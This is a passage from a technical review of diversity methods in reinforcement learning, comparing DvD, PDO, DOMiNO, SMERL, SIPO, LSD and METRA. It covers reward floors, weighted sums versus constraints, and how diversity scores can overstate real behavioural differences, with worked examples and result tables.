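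Four standard control tasks tested whether encouraging diversity hurts performance when there is essentially one good solution. NSR-ES failed to train on any of them. DvD-ES did nearly as well as plain evolution strategies, and better on Walker2d, where a bonus for staying upright can trap a policy at a return of about 1000.

The simulated humanoid has a similar trap, since standing still for a whole episode earns a return of 5000. DvD-TD3 trained five policies for a total of one million steps, in seven runs. The median return of its best policy was 6091, compared with 5727 for a single TD3 policy and 5654 for five policies with no diversity term. Both differences were statistically significant. Training five policies without the diversity term gave no advantage over training one, so the gain of about 6% over TD3 seems to come from the determinant and its adaptive weight.

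These figures describe the best policy in each population, or the best in each direction for the two-way tasks. They show that DvD helps with exploration, but not that the other policies were nearly optimal. The comparison with NSR-ES doesn't isolate the determinant's effect either, because DvD also updates its policies jointly and adapts the weight on diversity.

### Separate phases for reward and diversity

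Jiang, Piao and colleagues (2024), in *Phasic Diversity Optimization for Population-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a bandit is the wrong tool for setting the weight. A poor value of λ can damage a policy long after the bandit has stopped choosing it, and success rates do change as policies learn. Their method, PDO, never adds reward and diversity together. It repeats two phases:

1. Each policy trains on reward alone, and the algorithm offers the result to an archive.
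2. The algorithm copies the best policies from the archive, trains the copies to maximise their determinant, tests them, and offers them to the archive as well.

The archive can be a MAP-Elites grid or a list ranked by return, where a new policy must outperform the worst one stored to enter. The original policies stay in the archive, so the second phase can optimize strongly for diversity without losing a good policy. A ranked list works somewhat like a reward floor that rises during training, while a grid can still hold weak policies in cells that would otherwise be empty.

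The main test was a simulated dogfight against a scripted opponent. An aircraft earned 1 point for each step it locked onto its target, up to about 1000 per episode. Every method trained five policies and filled a 100-cell grid based on average use of two flight controls.

| Method | Best return | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|
| Population training without a diversity phase | 968 | 20.2 |
| DvD | 575 | 33.0 |
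| DvD with another kernel and bandit rule | 634 | 40.0 |
| PDO | 972 | 50.8 |

DvD filled more cells than training without diversity, but its best return was 41% lower. PDO filled the most cells, 50.8, without that loss. Some of those cells held aircraft that had not learned to attack effectively, so 50.8 overstates the number of good strategies. Longer diversity phases also tended to lower the worst return in the archive. On four standard simulated robots, PDO had the highest final reward of the diversity methods on three and came close to the best on the fourth.

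### What to do when the determinant is zero

Population training often replaces a weak policy with a copy of a strong one, which makes the determinant zero. The usual formula for its gradient then fails, because it needs the inverse of the similarity matrix. Jiang and colleagues therefore multiply the similarities between different policies by a number β slightly below 1 and leave the diagonal at 1. With β = 0.9, two identical policies have a determinant of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 instead of 0. The gradient can then be computed, but it doesn't separate exact copies under the squared exponential kernel, because that kernel's slope is zero at zero distance. Further training has to make the copies differ first.

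A population of ten policies with one duplicate also scores zero, the same as ten copies of one policy. Perez Nieves and colleagues therefore replace the determinant with the average size of a subset drawn by the determinantal point process. Each eigenvalue v of the similarity matrix contributes v/(v + 1) to this average. One policy scores 0.5, two completely dissimilar policies score 1, and two identical ones score 0.67, so a copy adds much less than a new behaviour. Their matrix compares policies by their payoffs against different opponents rather than by their actions. In a game built from 888 StarCraft policies, their method used fewer than 50 to reach a strategy harder to exploit than those of the methods it was compared with.

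Chen, Aggarwal and Lan (2022) chose the same measure in *A Unified Algorithm Framework for Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* to train skills without an extrinsic reward. A simulated robot barely moves at the start of training, so the states in an episode are nearly identical. The determinant of their similarity matrix is then almost zero and gives the robot nothing to learn from.

### Direct comparisons with pairwise scores

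Recent work applies determinants to groups of outputs from one generative model, including reasoning by language models in *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) and videos in *Diverse Video Generation with Determinantal Point Process-Guided Policy Optimization* (2025). An experiment in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) isolates the choice of score better than the DvD paper does. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a language model to recommend a city to visit, using two versions of their method that differed only in the diversity score, and sampled 100 recommendations from each. Two cities dominated the answers after training with average distance, as the clustering argument predicts, while training with a determinant produced a much wider range.

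But the determinant doesn't always preserve performance better. In *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested both scores on an agent that does household tasks through text. Without a diversity bonus, the agent succeeded 91.6% of the time.

| Behaviour that should vary | Success with average distance | Success with determinant |
|---|---|---|
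| Types of action | 86.8% | 91.6% |
| Places visited | 90.5% | 87.8% |

Pairwise terms are also still used to train populations. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* adds up the policies' returns and subtracts a penalty for each similar pair. The penalty grows with both policies' returns, so the objective can favour a lower return for a weak policy that closely resembles a much better one. If the two behave identically and have returns of 1 and 9, the weight on the weaker policy's return is 1 − ½·√9 = −0.5. In the paper's experiments, negative weights made training very unstable and led to degenerate behaviour from which policies couldn't easily recover. The practical algorithm, RePPO, therefore keeps the weight on extrinsic reward at 1. A determinant can include quality without this problem if the length of each policy's arrow represents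 its return, because a higher return can then never reduce the volume.

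## How much reward should be given up for difference?

A researcher can control the loss of reward by weighing it against difference or by capping it. DvD and the other weighted sums treat one unit of difference as worth a fixed amount of return. DOMiNO and SMERL cap the loss with the reward floor.

### A price or a cap

Suppose the delivery robot keeps route A and needs one more route. The weighted-sum method selects the route that maximizes return + c × distance from A.

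| Route | Return | Distance from A | Score at c = 1 | Score at c = 1.2 | Score at c = 1.3 | Score at c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 9.5 | 1 | 10.5 | 10.7 | 10.8 | 11.5 |
| C | 8 | 2 | 10 | 10.4 | 10.6 | 12 |
| D | 2 | 7.07 | 9.07 | 10.49 | 11.19 | 16.14 |

The choice jumps from B to D near c = 1.24, and C is never chosen. Going from B to C gives up 1.5 units of reward for one more unit of distance. Going from B to D gives up 7.5 for about 6.07 units of distance, or 1.24 per unit. Any value of c high enough to make C better than B therefore makes D better still. With a reward floor of 8, the robot takes C, the farthest route that meets the floor.

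If C earned 8.3 instead of 8, it would win only for c between 1.2 and 1.24, and a researcher who tried a few round values of c would miss it. Squaring the distances, as DOMiNO's objective does, makes C even harder to select. D then overtakes B at c ≈ 0.15, while C overtakes B only at c = 0.5.

*Characterizing nonconvex boundaries via scalarization* (Ma, Xia and Zhang, 2025) describes the general rule that weighted sums can find the whole boundary of what is achievable if the achievable combinations form a convex set, one with no dents. Weighted sums miss points inside a dent, and finding those requires solving a constrained problem. The simplest constraint is a floor on one objective, although Ma and colleagues note that this often takes more computation than their preferred method because the floor has to be adjusted repeatedly.

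### The scalarization fallacy

Fixed weights can fail even without a dent. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, considers tasks with several rewards, where the agent maximises one and must collect a minimum amount of each of the others. Weighting the rewards cannot always turn such a task into an ordinary one with a single reward. Szepesvári calls the belief that it can the scalarization fallacy.

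In one example, an agent chooses between two actions. The first costs 1 and the second is free, but the agent must take the first at least half the time. If x is the probability of the first action, the best choice is x = ½. Moving the constraint into the objective with a weight λ gives a new problem:

minimise x + λ(½ − x)

If λ is below 1, the best x is 0, which breaks the constraint. If λ is above 1, the best x is 1, which gives up twice as much as necessary. At exactly λ = 1, every x gives the same value, so the correct x is optimal but can't be distinguished from the others. A task with one reward always has an optimal policy that never randomises, whereas a constrained task may require randomness.

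Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy has the same average result. Playing at random is still the only safe strategy, because the opponent could change their play to exploit any other. Similarly, a multiplier has to keep responding to the policy.

The multiplier's speed relative to the policy also matters. Szepesvári simulated the two-action example and found that x settled at ½ when the multiplier adapted faster than the policy. When the policy adapted faster, x kept swinging between 0 and 1, yet nearly all the published methods that used two speeds had the policy adapt faster. In the Control Suite, DOMiNO uses learning rates of 0.001 for the multipliers and 0.0001 for the network. This seems to match the setting in which x settled, but the rates are not directly comparable because the multipliers and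 the network use different optimisers.

An adaptive multiplier doesn't solve the problem with route C, because the agent is always maximising a weighted sum. If the robot switched to the best route after every update, it would alternate between B and D. Taking B four times in five and D once gives an average return of exactly 8. The average features are then (1.8, 1), which is 2.06 from A, so this mixture formally beats C. But it is a poor alternative to A, since one delivery in five takes the bad route.

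Training changes a neural network's policy in small steps, so the network may settle on an intermediate policy instead of jumping, although the theory doesn't guarantee this.

### DOMiNO's multipliers against three alternatives

Zahavy and colleagues compared four ways of combining reward and diversity, using sets of ten policies for the standing walker. The methods were DOMiNO's multipliers, fixed weights on the two rewards, SMERL, and reverse SMERL, which adds the extrinsic reward only below the floor. SMERL and reverse SMERL both multiply the diversity reward by a fixed weight c. All four methods used DOMiNO's repulsive diversity reward, so this version of SMERL had the original's switch but not its discriminator.

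The delivery example shows why the weight c still matters in the two methods that have a floor. Reverse SMERL in effect subtracts any shortfall below the floor from c × distance. If the robot again keeps A and the floor is 8, the second route is as follows:

| Method | Lower values of c | Higher values of c |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | B, below 1.24 | D, above 1.24 |
| SMERL | B, below 1.5 | C, above 1.5 |
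| Reverse SMERL | C, below 1.18 | D, above 1.18 |

SMERL needs a large enough c to make difference worthwhile, while reverse SMERL needs a small enough c to make the floor hold.

In the walker experiment, fixed weights produced either diverse sets with poor reward or high-reward sets with little diversity. Lowering α in DOMiNO moved the results gradually along the best combinations of reward and diversity that any method found. SMERL reached some of these combinations with suitable settings, but many other settings gave worse results.

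SMERL's weight, c, also failed to transfer between set sizes. Zahavy and colleagues found that c = 0.5 worked well for ten policies, then used it for sets of other sizes. At every other size and every α they tried, every policy only maximised the extrinsic reward, and the set had no diversity. A likely reason is that the diversity reward depends on the distance to the nearest neighbour, which changes with set size, while c stays fixed. DOMiNO's multipliers adjust to such changes.

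The argument for Lagrange multipliers is more about convenience than the best achievable result. Zahavy and colleagues acknowledge that SMERL and reverse SMERL performed similarly when properly tuned, which they consider reasonable because SMERL and DOMiNO solve the same constrained problem. But tuning can be difficult. For SMERL, c = 0.5 seemed best on the original task, but c = 1 did better when they tested the policies on altered walkers. With c = 1, SMERL and DOMiNO were the best methods overall, and both consistently beat fixed weights.

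### Varying α, the target distance and the set size

Zahavy and colleagues also varied DOMiNO's settings on the standing walker, with five training runs for each combination. For a given α, sets of different sizes earned roughly the same extrinsic reward, so the minimum-reward constraint worked as intended. Lowering α reduced the reward and increased the diversity. Larger sets had lower diversity scores, because the score depends on each policy's distance from its nearest neighbour and more policies have to fit in the same space.

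The Van der Waals reward adds a second control, the target distance ℓ₀. In sets of ten policies, the results for different values of α and ℓ₀ formed a grid, with α setting the reward and ℓ₀ setting the distance between policies. A user who wants policies a certain distance apart can therefore set that distance directly instead of lowering α until the policies are far enough apart.

A further experiment removed the floor and added the Van der Waals reward to the extrinsic reward. The policies still ended up about ℓ₀ apart. For example, the measured diversity was about 0.25 at ℓ₀ = 0.25. But when ℓ₀ was large, only small sets of policies reached that distance without losing performance.

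For a given α, the near-optimal region has a fixed size, so only a limited number of policies fit in it at a given spacing. If the near-optimal policies lay on a line of length 1 in feature space, five would fit at a spacing of 0.25, but only three at 0.5. A fourth would have to be less than 0.5 from another policy or fall outside the near-optimal region. Asking for fewer policies may therefore be a better way to increase the difference between them than lowering α.

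### Why a lower floor does not always buy more difference

Lowering α usually increased diversity in these experiments, but not always on walker.walk, which rewards walking. Zahavy and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the exceptions.

The first is that DOMiNO's policies tend to end up at the minimum allowed reward. As α falls, the set of policies that earn *exactly* the minimum can shrink, even though the set that earns *at least* the minimum cannot. In the delivery example, three routes earn at least 8, but only C earns exactly 8, so a search that tends toward the minimum may overlook the other two.

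The second concerns the task, which at α = 0.5 requires the walker to earn only half the reward of a good walk. "Half walking" may be less stable than walking properly, so there may be fewer distinct ways to do it.

Neither explanation means that less diversity was available, so if the diversity score falls as α falls, the search has missed a more diverse set of policies. A user who trains at several values of α should therefore compare all the resulting sets, including those from stricter reward floors.

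### The zero point of the reward

The choice between a ratio and a gap makes a large difference on HalfCheetah-Goal, where the reward is minus the distance to the goal. SMERL's best policy had a return of −72.3 on this task. If we treat that as the best possible return, a ratio of 0.9 requires a return of at least −65.1, which no policy can reach.

Adding 3 to the reward at every step would make the returns positive. The runner starts 3 units from the goal, so if it stood still, it would earn 0 over a 500-step episode instead of −1,500. The change adds 1,500 to every return, which keeps the ranking of the policies the same but changes which of them meet the near-optimality constraint.

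| Rule | Floor in the original units | SMERL policies that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 0.9, original reward | −65.1 | 0 of 5 |
| Ratio of 0.9, with 3 added per step | −215.1 | 5 of 5 |
| Ratio of 0.99, with 3 added per step | −86.6 | 3 of 5 |
| Gap of 7.2, either reward | −79.5 | 2 of 5 |

The gap gives the same floor for both rewards, but it depends on the units of the reward, so the researcher has to choose a new gap for every task.

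One way to get the advantages of both is to measure the ratio from a reference policy, such as one that stands still or acts at random. If R₀ is the reference policy's return, the floor becomes R₀ + α(R⋆ − R₀). Adding a constant to the reward or multiplying it by a positive number then leaves the same policies above the floor. The choice of reference still matters, because standing still scores so low on HalfCheetah-Goal that even a policy with a return of −133.1 passes at α = 0.9. Papers should therefore report R₀ and R⋆ along with α, so that readers can see how much reward the policies may lose.

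### Errors in the best return

When the floor is a fraction α of the estimated R⋆, an error in the estimate changes the floor in proportion. Suppose the best possible return is 10 and α is 0.9. If the estimate is 8, the floor is 7.2, and the policies need to reach only 72% of the true best. If the estimate is 11, the floor is 9.9, and they need to reach 99%. At α = 0.95, the same overestimate would put the floor at 10.45, which no policy can reach.

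SMERL's estimate stays fixed during training, while DOMiNO's changes as its first policy learns. Braun and colleagues found that a changing estimate strongly affects stability. It suppresses diversity and keeps shifting the target if it changes too quickly, and the policies cannot learn efficiently if it changes too slowly. Their method uses the highest return that any policy has reached so far, which never falls.

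After the search, it makes sense to train several ordinary policies with different random seeds and compare each policy it found with the best of them, because a policy that passed during training may be well below the intended floor.

### Floors for separate objectives and separate states

A single α treats all losses of reward alike, although a small loss of speed may matter much less than a small loss of safety. *Learning Diverse Skills for Local Navigation under Multi-constraint Optimality* therefore divides the rewards into groups, each with its own optimality ratio. A walking robot could have a loose constraint on speed and a strict one on the terms that discourage risky movements. The paper argues that these terms matter especially when a policy is moved from simulation to a physical robot.

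A floor on average return also lets good results in one situation make up for poor results in another, so the best policy can depend on how often each situation occurs. In another of Szepesvári's examples, an agent starts on the left or the right. Moving from left to right raises the main reward but lowers a second one, which must meet a minimum. If three quarters of episodes start on the left, the best policy moves in a third of those, but if every episode starts on the left, it must never move.

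In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava and colleagues (2025) study ranking objectives strictly instead, so that a less important objective matters only when policies tie on the more important one. They show that optimal policies under such a ranking keep many desirable properties of single-reward policies that are lost in constrained problems. But if the delivery robot ranked return above difference, it could not give up any return for difference and would choose only A.

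Another approach gives each state its own multiplier. *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* trained such a multiplier in 2024, much like a classifier. The target is 1 in states where the predicted behaviour differs from what the user requested by more than the allowed error, and 0 elsewhere.

Recent work on physical robots also uses multipliers that vary by state. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) maximises return while keeping the policy close to a model of how a person intervenes. The permitted deviation is proportional to the standard deviation of the person's actions, so the limit is tighter where the person acts more consistently. *BEE* (2026) also learns a multiplier λ for each state, and uses human corrections to shape the constraint instead of as actions to imitate. To keep large multipliers from destabilising training, it divides the objective by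 1 + λ, so at λ = 9 the constraint has a weight of 0.9 and the return 0.1. DOMiNO's sigmoid gives weights of the same form, since σ(μ) = λ/(1 + λ) when μ = log λ.

Neither of these robot-learning methods searches for a diverse set of policies, but a reward floor could vary by state in the same way. For example, a robot arm might approach a cup along many paths but have almost no freedom in how it grips the handle.

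### Choosing α

The right value of α depends first on how often the alternatives will be used. Suppose the robot normally takes route A and switches to C only on the 5% of days when A is closed. Its average return is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 8 = 9.9, which is 1% less than if it took A every day. If it instead chooses A or C with equal probability each day, its average return is 9, which is 10% less. Both cases need α = 0.8 to admit C. Backup policies can therefore have a lower α than policies in regular use, if the robot can tell when to switch.

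Some purposes don't require a reward floor. If diversity is just a means of finding higher reward, as with DvD's bandit, only the best policy has to be good. RSPO's later policies get lower returns, but that is acceptable when the aim is to survey a game's equilibria.

If people will choose among the policies, α should reflect how much the reward leaves out. An engineer who knows that the reward omits noise and wear has reason to consider policies with returns well below the best. If the reward already covers nearly everything that matters, the same loss of return is harder to justify.

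Noise limits how narrow the margin can usefully be. Suppose the delivery robot's return on each run of a route is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. With a floor of 9, route B qualifies because its average is 9.5, but about 40% of its runs fall below the floor. Route C doesn't qualify, but about 31% of its runs reach the floor. A test based on a single run, like SMERL's, would often misjudge both routes. Putting B's average two standard errors above the floor would take 64 runs.

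The margin on HalfCheetah-Goal was a tenth of the best return, or about 7, which was probably smaller than the noise. Kumar and colleagues report that one policy scored −72.9, −88.2 and −72.9 with obstacles of height 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The 15-point drop at height 0.4 is more likely due to chance than to the obstacle, because the policy scored the same at 0.5 as at 0.3.

The consequences of failure matter because α usually limits only the loss in average reward. If a task gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the best policy always succeeds, α = 0.9 allows every alternative to fail one time in ten. That may be fine for a robot that can pick up a dropped box and try again, but not for one that carries glass. When a single failure would do serious damage, failures should be limited separately.

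There is little evidence for any default value. Zahavy and colleagues used 0.9 in the Control Suite and 0.7 for BipedalWalker, a different simulated walker. Kumar and colleagues tried gaps of 10%, 20% and 30% of the baseline's return on HalfCheetah-Goal and found that 10% gave the most robust policies. However, they used only one training run for each setting. They also didn't try gaps below 10%, which might have worked better. They chose the gap by testing policies with an obstacle in the way, which requires some idea of what might change.

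That suggests starting with a strict floor, testing the set against the failures that matter, and lowering α only if no policy in the set works under them. If a flood could close both A and B, the set at α = 0.9 fails because it contains only those two routes. Lowering α to 0.8 adds C, which stays open, so there is no reason to go lower and admit D.

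## When does a high diversity score hide policies that are really the same?

A search that maximises a diversity score can end in degenerate diversity, where policies earn a high diversity score without solving the task in different ways. A reward floor does not prevent this, because it only ensures that every policy performs well enough. How degenerate diversity arises depends on what the score measures.

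### Small changes in action

Zhou and colleagues found a clear case in a StarCraft II battle between two colossi and 64 zerg. They used DvD's determinant to measure the population diversity of the policies from four methods, and counted the distinct strategies by watching replays.

| Method | Distinct strategies | Population diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated PPO | 1 | 0.981 |
| Population training with cross-entropy | 2 | 1.000 |
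| DvD | 3 | 1.000 |
| RSPO | 4 | 1.000 |

The diversity score has a maximum of 1, and policies that all look the same can score within 2% of it, so the score cannot distinguish two strategies from four. Zhou and colleagues suspect that small differences in timing cause this. A unit that attacks and then moves looks the same as one that moves and then attacks, but at any given moment the two policies assign very different probabilities to each action.

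The way actions are encoded may add to the problem. Parker-Holder and colleagues designed DvD for continuous actions, but StarCraft's actions are discrete, so Zhou and colleagues compared the logarithms of the action probabilities. Suppose one policy takes a pointless action 1% of the time and another takes it 0.01% of the time. The logarithms differ by 4.6, and with a length-scale of 1 this difference alone gives the pair a determinant of 1.000, even though both policies almost never take the action.

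Small differences also add up across states. If two policies differ by 0.2 in one of the 120 numbers that DvD records for a robot with six motors, their determinant is 0.04, but it rises to 0.99 if they differ by that much in all 120. On the simulated humanoid, repeated PPO runs scored 0.965 without any diversity reward, which left other methods little room to score higher. Zhou and colleagues widened the kernel for a later humanoid test, and scores for pairs of policies then ranged from 0.604 to 0.748. This makes the scores easier to compare, but it doesn't show whether a difference in action changes what the robot does.

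A score can also overstate diversity if it compares policies on a fixed set of states from elsewhere, because some of those states may rarely arise. For example, two walking policies that differ only in what they do after a fall behave identically if neither ever falls. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which measures how much repeated runs of an algorithm differ, instead evaluates policies in states that the algorithm's own policies reach. Doing the same would not fix the StarCraft score, because the units attack and move in states they do visit.

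### The ceiling on mutual information

With five policies, SMERL's discriminator reward cannot exceed log 5, or about 1.61 per step. Suppose five walkers have the same gait but hold one arm at angles 2 degrees apart, and each arm normally varies by about 0.2 degrees. The discriminator can identify each policy almost perfectly from the arm, so all five receive nearly the full 1.61, about as much as five different gaits could.

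Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* that mutual information stays the same when the states are rescaled or transformed in any other reversible way. Many different sets of skills therefore maximize it, and training tends to find the easiest, usually a set of static poses. The researchers tested DIAYN, which supplies SMERL's diversity reward, and DADS, another method based on mutual information, on a simulated half-cheetah and four-legged ant. After training, the robots ended closer to their starting states than if they had acted at random. A robot that stays still has more predictable states, which makes its skill easier to identify. In a task with hurdles, training the skills for longer made them less useful.

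Those experiments had no extrinsic reward. SMERL's reward floor would exclude a robot that stands still when it should run, but it would still allow five versions of one gait. Fu and colleagues, who introduced SIPO, trained four SMERL policies on a simulated humanoid. The average distance between their joint torques was only 0.01, compared with 0.40 for DvD. The discriminator may have been able to identify the policies from tiny differences, or the diversity reward may have had little effect. The torque distance alone is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

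### Rewarding distance with LSD and METRA

The method that Park, Choi and colleagues propose, LSD, gives each skill a direction z and rewards it for moving far in that direction. A neural network φ maps each state to a point in a small space, and training maximises

(φ(last state) − φ(first state)) · z

subject to ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for every pair of states x and y

The constraint keeps the network's outputs for any two states no further apart than the states themselves, so a higher score requires a larger change of state. Without it, the network could multiply its outputs by 1,000 and raise the score without the robot moving any further. The total score is also the sum of a reward for each step, (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z, which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise.

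LSD's skills took the ant far from its starting point in almost every direction. With 16 separate skills instead of a continuous range, the ant learned five ways of travelling, six rotations, three poses and two flips.

Rewarding distance can also reward identical behaviour, depending on how the skills are encoded. Suppose five skills have the codes (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and so on, and all of them make the robot run the same 10 metres. If φ puts this distance in its first coordinate, the first skill gets a reward of 10 and the others get 0, so the average is 2 even though the skills behave identically. LSD therefore gives each skill a 1 in its own coordinate and −¼ in the other four. The first skill then gets 10 and the others get −2.5 each, so the average is 0.

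The distance between states must also reflect differences in behavior. The difference in pixel values between two camera images may be a poor measure of what the robot has done. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) instead uses temporal distance, the minimum number of steps needed to get from one state to another. It keeps LSD's reward but lets φ change by at most 1 per step. A slightly different pose is then close because the robot can reach it quickly, while the far side of a room is distant because getting there takes many steps.

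The METRA paper compares METRA with 11 earlier methods in five environments. Only METRA learned to move a four-legged robot and a humanoid in varied directions from images alone, with coloured floors that revealed the robot's location. One limitation is that distance in METRA's space is the same in both directions, even when temporal distance is not. Going from the top of a cliff to the bottom may take one step and returning may take a hundred, but METRA can place the two at most one unit apart.

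Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, agree that METRA performs well but dispute the explanation for it. They show that METRA's training procedure limits the change in φ only on average, and that the resulting objective approximates a known lower bound on mutual information. The policy's reward combines mutual information with a term that encourages exploration. Their simpler method, which keeps mutual information, performed about as well as METRA on six control tasks. Mutual information does have a ceiling, but weak exploration may contribute just as much to DIAYN's static poses.

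LSD and METRA learn skills without extrinsic reward, so they don't show how to find different solutions to one task. For example, if the task is to stand still, a skill that makes the agent run a long way is useless, however distinct it is.

### The choice and scale of features

The distance between features depends on their units. In the delivery example, among the routes that earn at least 8, C is furthest from A, at a distance of 2, while B is 1 away. If we measure distance east in units a third as long, B moves from (1, 0) to (3, 0) and becomes the furthest, although the routes haven't changed. The same problem occurs with robots, because joint positions and velocities have different units. LSD handles this by dividing each measurement by its typical variation under random actions.

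Other transformations also imply a judgement about which differences matter. RePPO, the method in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, scales each feature d to lie between −1 and 1 and then converts it to log((1 + d)/(1 − d)), which stretches differences near the limits. If the feature is the share of time a foot spends on the ground, an increase from 94.5% to 99.5% counts about 12 times as much as an increase from 50% to 55%.

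Some features may have nothing to do with the task. If a robot can switch a lamp on and off and the features include the lamp's state, two policies with the same gait can look very different. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that SIPO would fail in this way. When they added random noise to SIPO's input in a football game, it still found three strategies on average. But the noise was equally random for every policy, so it couldn't make one look different from another. A feature that the policy controls, such as the lamp, would be a harder test.

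In the same football experiments, a plausible diversity score ranked two sets of policies in the wrong order. Fu and colleagues first measured diversity by state entropy, which is higher when the states a set visits are more spread out. A set of ordinary policies that kept passing to the same player scored 0.0397, while a set from SIPO with four distinct passing patterns scored only 0.0378. This happened because shooting from a different position changed the state a lot, while an extra pass between nearby players barely changed it.

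### Mixing good behaviour with bad

A floor on average return lets a policy mix good behaviour with bad. For example, the delivery robot can meet a floor of 8 by taking four trips on route B for every one on route D. This mixture is slightly further from A than route C is, so a search for the policy furthest from A ranks it above C.

This follows from the geometry of the problem. When the robot can choose routes at random, its average return and features can be any weighted average of those of the four routes. These averages form a solid shape with A, B, C and D at its corners. The corners are the extreme points, the ones that are not mixtures of other points. Requiring a return of at least 8 cuts off the part of the shape around D and creates new corners where the cut crosses an edge:

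| Corner after the cut | Return | Distance from A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 9.5 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 2 |
| A on 75% of trips, D on 25% | 8 | 1.77 |
| B on 80% of trips, D on 20% | 8 | 2.06 |

Distance from A is convex, so along any line segment it is largest at one of the ends. Its maximum over the whole shape is therefore at a corner, and two of the five corners are now mixtures that include the bad route.

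The same thing can happen in larger problems. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) proves that, in continuous-time tasks with N constraints, each extreme point combines at most N + 1 extreme points of the unconstrained problem. Similarly, Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023) prove in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* that, in discrete-time tasks without discounting, the solution to a problem with J constraints mixes at most J + 1 deterministic policies. A single reward floor can therefore produce a mixture of two deterministic policies.

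Without a floor, a search that maximises mutual information avoids such mixtures. Eysenbach and colleagues show that its skills always lie at the original corners, so each is the optimal policy for some reward. The mixture of B and D is never the only optimal policy, because B and D are also optimal whenever it is.

Checking individual episodes reveals this mixture, since one trip in five returns only 2. SMERL's switch does this during training and gives no diversity reward for the trips along D. But a policy can also mix behaviours within an episode. Suppose a walker earns 1 for every step it stands and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.9, it could stand for 90% of every episode and lie down for the rest. Ten policies could stand in the same way and lie down in ten different ways, and every episode would meet the return constraint. A researcher would have to look at the reward over time to detect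 this. The constraint allows such mixtures, though training in small steps may never find them.

Encouraging randomness within a single policy has a similar effect. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* points out that the best policy for a reward with an entropy bonus gives every action some probability, including very bad ones. In the delivery example, an entropy bonus with weight 2 makes the robot take D on about 0.8% of trips. Some diversity bonuses have the same flaw and can also rank a policy above one that earns more reward.

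### SIPO's case for comparing states

SIPO (State-based Intrinsic-reward Policy Optimization) measures the distance between the states that two policies visit. Fu and colleagues motivate it with a grid of 25 squares where an agent must travel from the top left to the bottom right. Two routes zigzag close to the diagonal, while another follows the edge. Most people would call the two diagonal routes similar, but several common measures do not rate them as similar.

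| Measure | Between the diagonal routes | Between a diagonal route and the edge route |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of actions | infinite | infinite |
| Share of visited states where actions differ | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Distance between action vectors | 2.6 | 1 |
| Distance between positions | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Earth mover's distance between positions | 5.7 | 11.3 |

The diagonal routes choose different actions in many squares. But a diagonal route and the edge route differ only at the start, because after that they visit different squares and there is little left to compare. The last two measures use positions, and their results match intuition. Earth mover's distance is the least total movement needed to turn one set of visited squares into the other.

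Measures based on occupancy can fail too. If two routes share no squares, a measure that considers only overlap gives the pair the same score whether the routes are one square apart or four. Fu and colleagues also describe a football team with an idle player far from the attack. Random movements by that player raise an action-based score without changing how the team plays.

Like RSPO, SIPO trains one policy at a time, but it enforces the novelty threshold δ with Lagrange multipliers instead of filtering episodes. There are two versions of its diversity reward:

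- **SIPO-RBF** penalises a state according to its similarity to states that an earlier policy visited, using the squared exponential kernel.
- **SIPO-WD** is based on earth mover's distance, also known as Wasserstein distance. A network learns to score states so that the new policy's states score higher than the earlier policy's, but the score can change only gradually with distance.

SIPO-RBF and SIPO-WD both use the last four states together, so they can detect some differences in movement as well as position. The kernel in SIPO-RBF levels off, much like the one in DvD, while SIPO-WD has no such ceiling. At the recommended width, the penalty has almost vanished once states are 0.5 apart, so SIPO-RBF barely rewards greater distances.

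Fu and colleagues prove that SIPO converges to a point where small changes no longer help, if return and distance vary smoothly. The proof caps each multiplier at Λ and allows a policy to fall short of the threshold δ by up to 1/Λ when returns lie between 0 and 1. The experiments used a cap of 10, which allows a shortfall of 0.1. The thresholds for SIPO-WD in football were only 0.004 to 0.012, so the proof doesn't guarantee any difference between the policies at those settings.

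### What SIPO found

Fu and colleagues trained four policies with each method on the simulated humanoid and measured the distance between the policies' joint torques, which SIPO's diversity reward did not use.

| Method | Average return | Torque distance |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5299 | not reported |
| DIPG | 5191 | 0.12 |
| DvD | 4498 | 0.40 |
| SMERL | 4253 | 0.01 |
| SIPO-WD | 3763 | 0.71 |
| SIPO-RBF | 3508 | 0.53 |
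| RSPO | 1455 | 0.53 |

SIPO-WD had the most varied torques, but its average return was 71% of PPO's. RSPO matched SIPO-RBF's torque distance with only 27% of PPO's return, so much of its variety may have come from policies that moved badly in different ways. Torques are also close to being actions, so this score may have some of the weaknesses that Fu and colleagues criticise in action-based scores. Their own implementation of DOMiNO had a torque distance of 0.01, but that result may reflect their settings more than the method.

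For football, they replaced state entropy with a count of passing routes. In a winning episode, they listed which player was nearest to the ball at each moment, left out the moments when it was between players, and removed consecutive repeats. Two policies counted as different if their lists differed. The table shows the average number of routes in sets of four policies:

| Method | Three attackers against one defender | Counter-attack | Corner kick |
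|---|---|---|---|
| SIPO-RBF | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| SIPO-WD | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| DIPG | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Repeated PPO | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| RSPO | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
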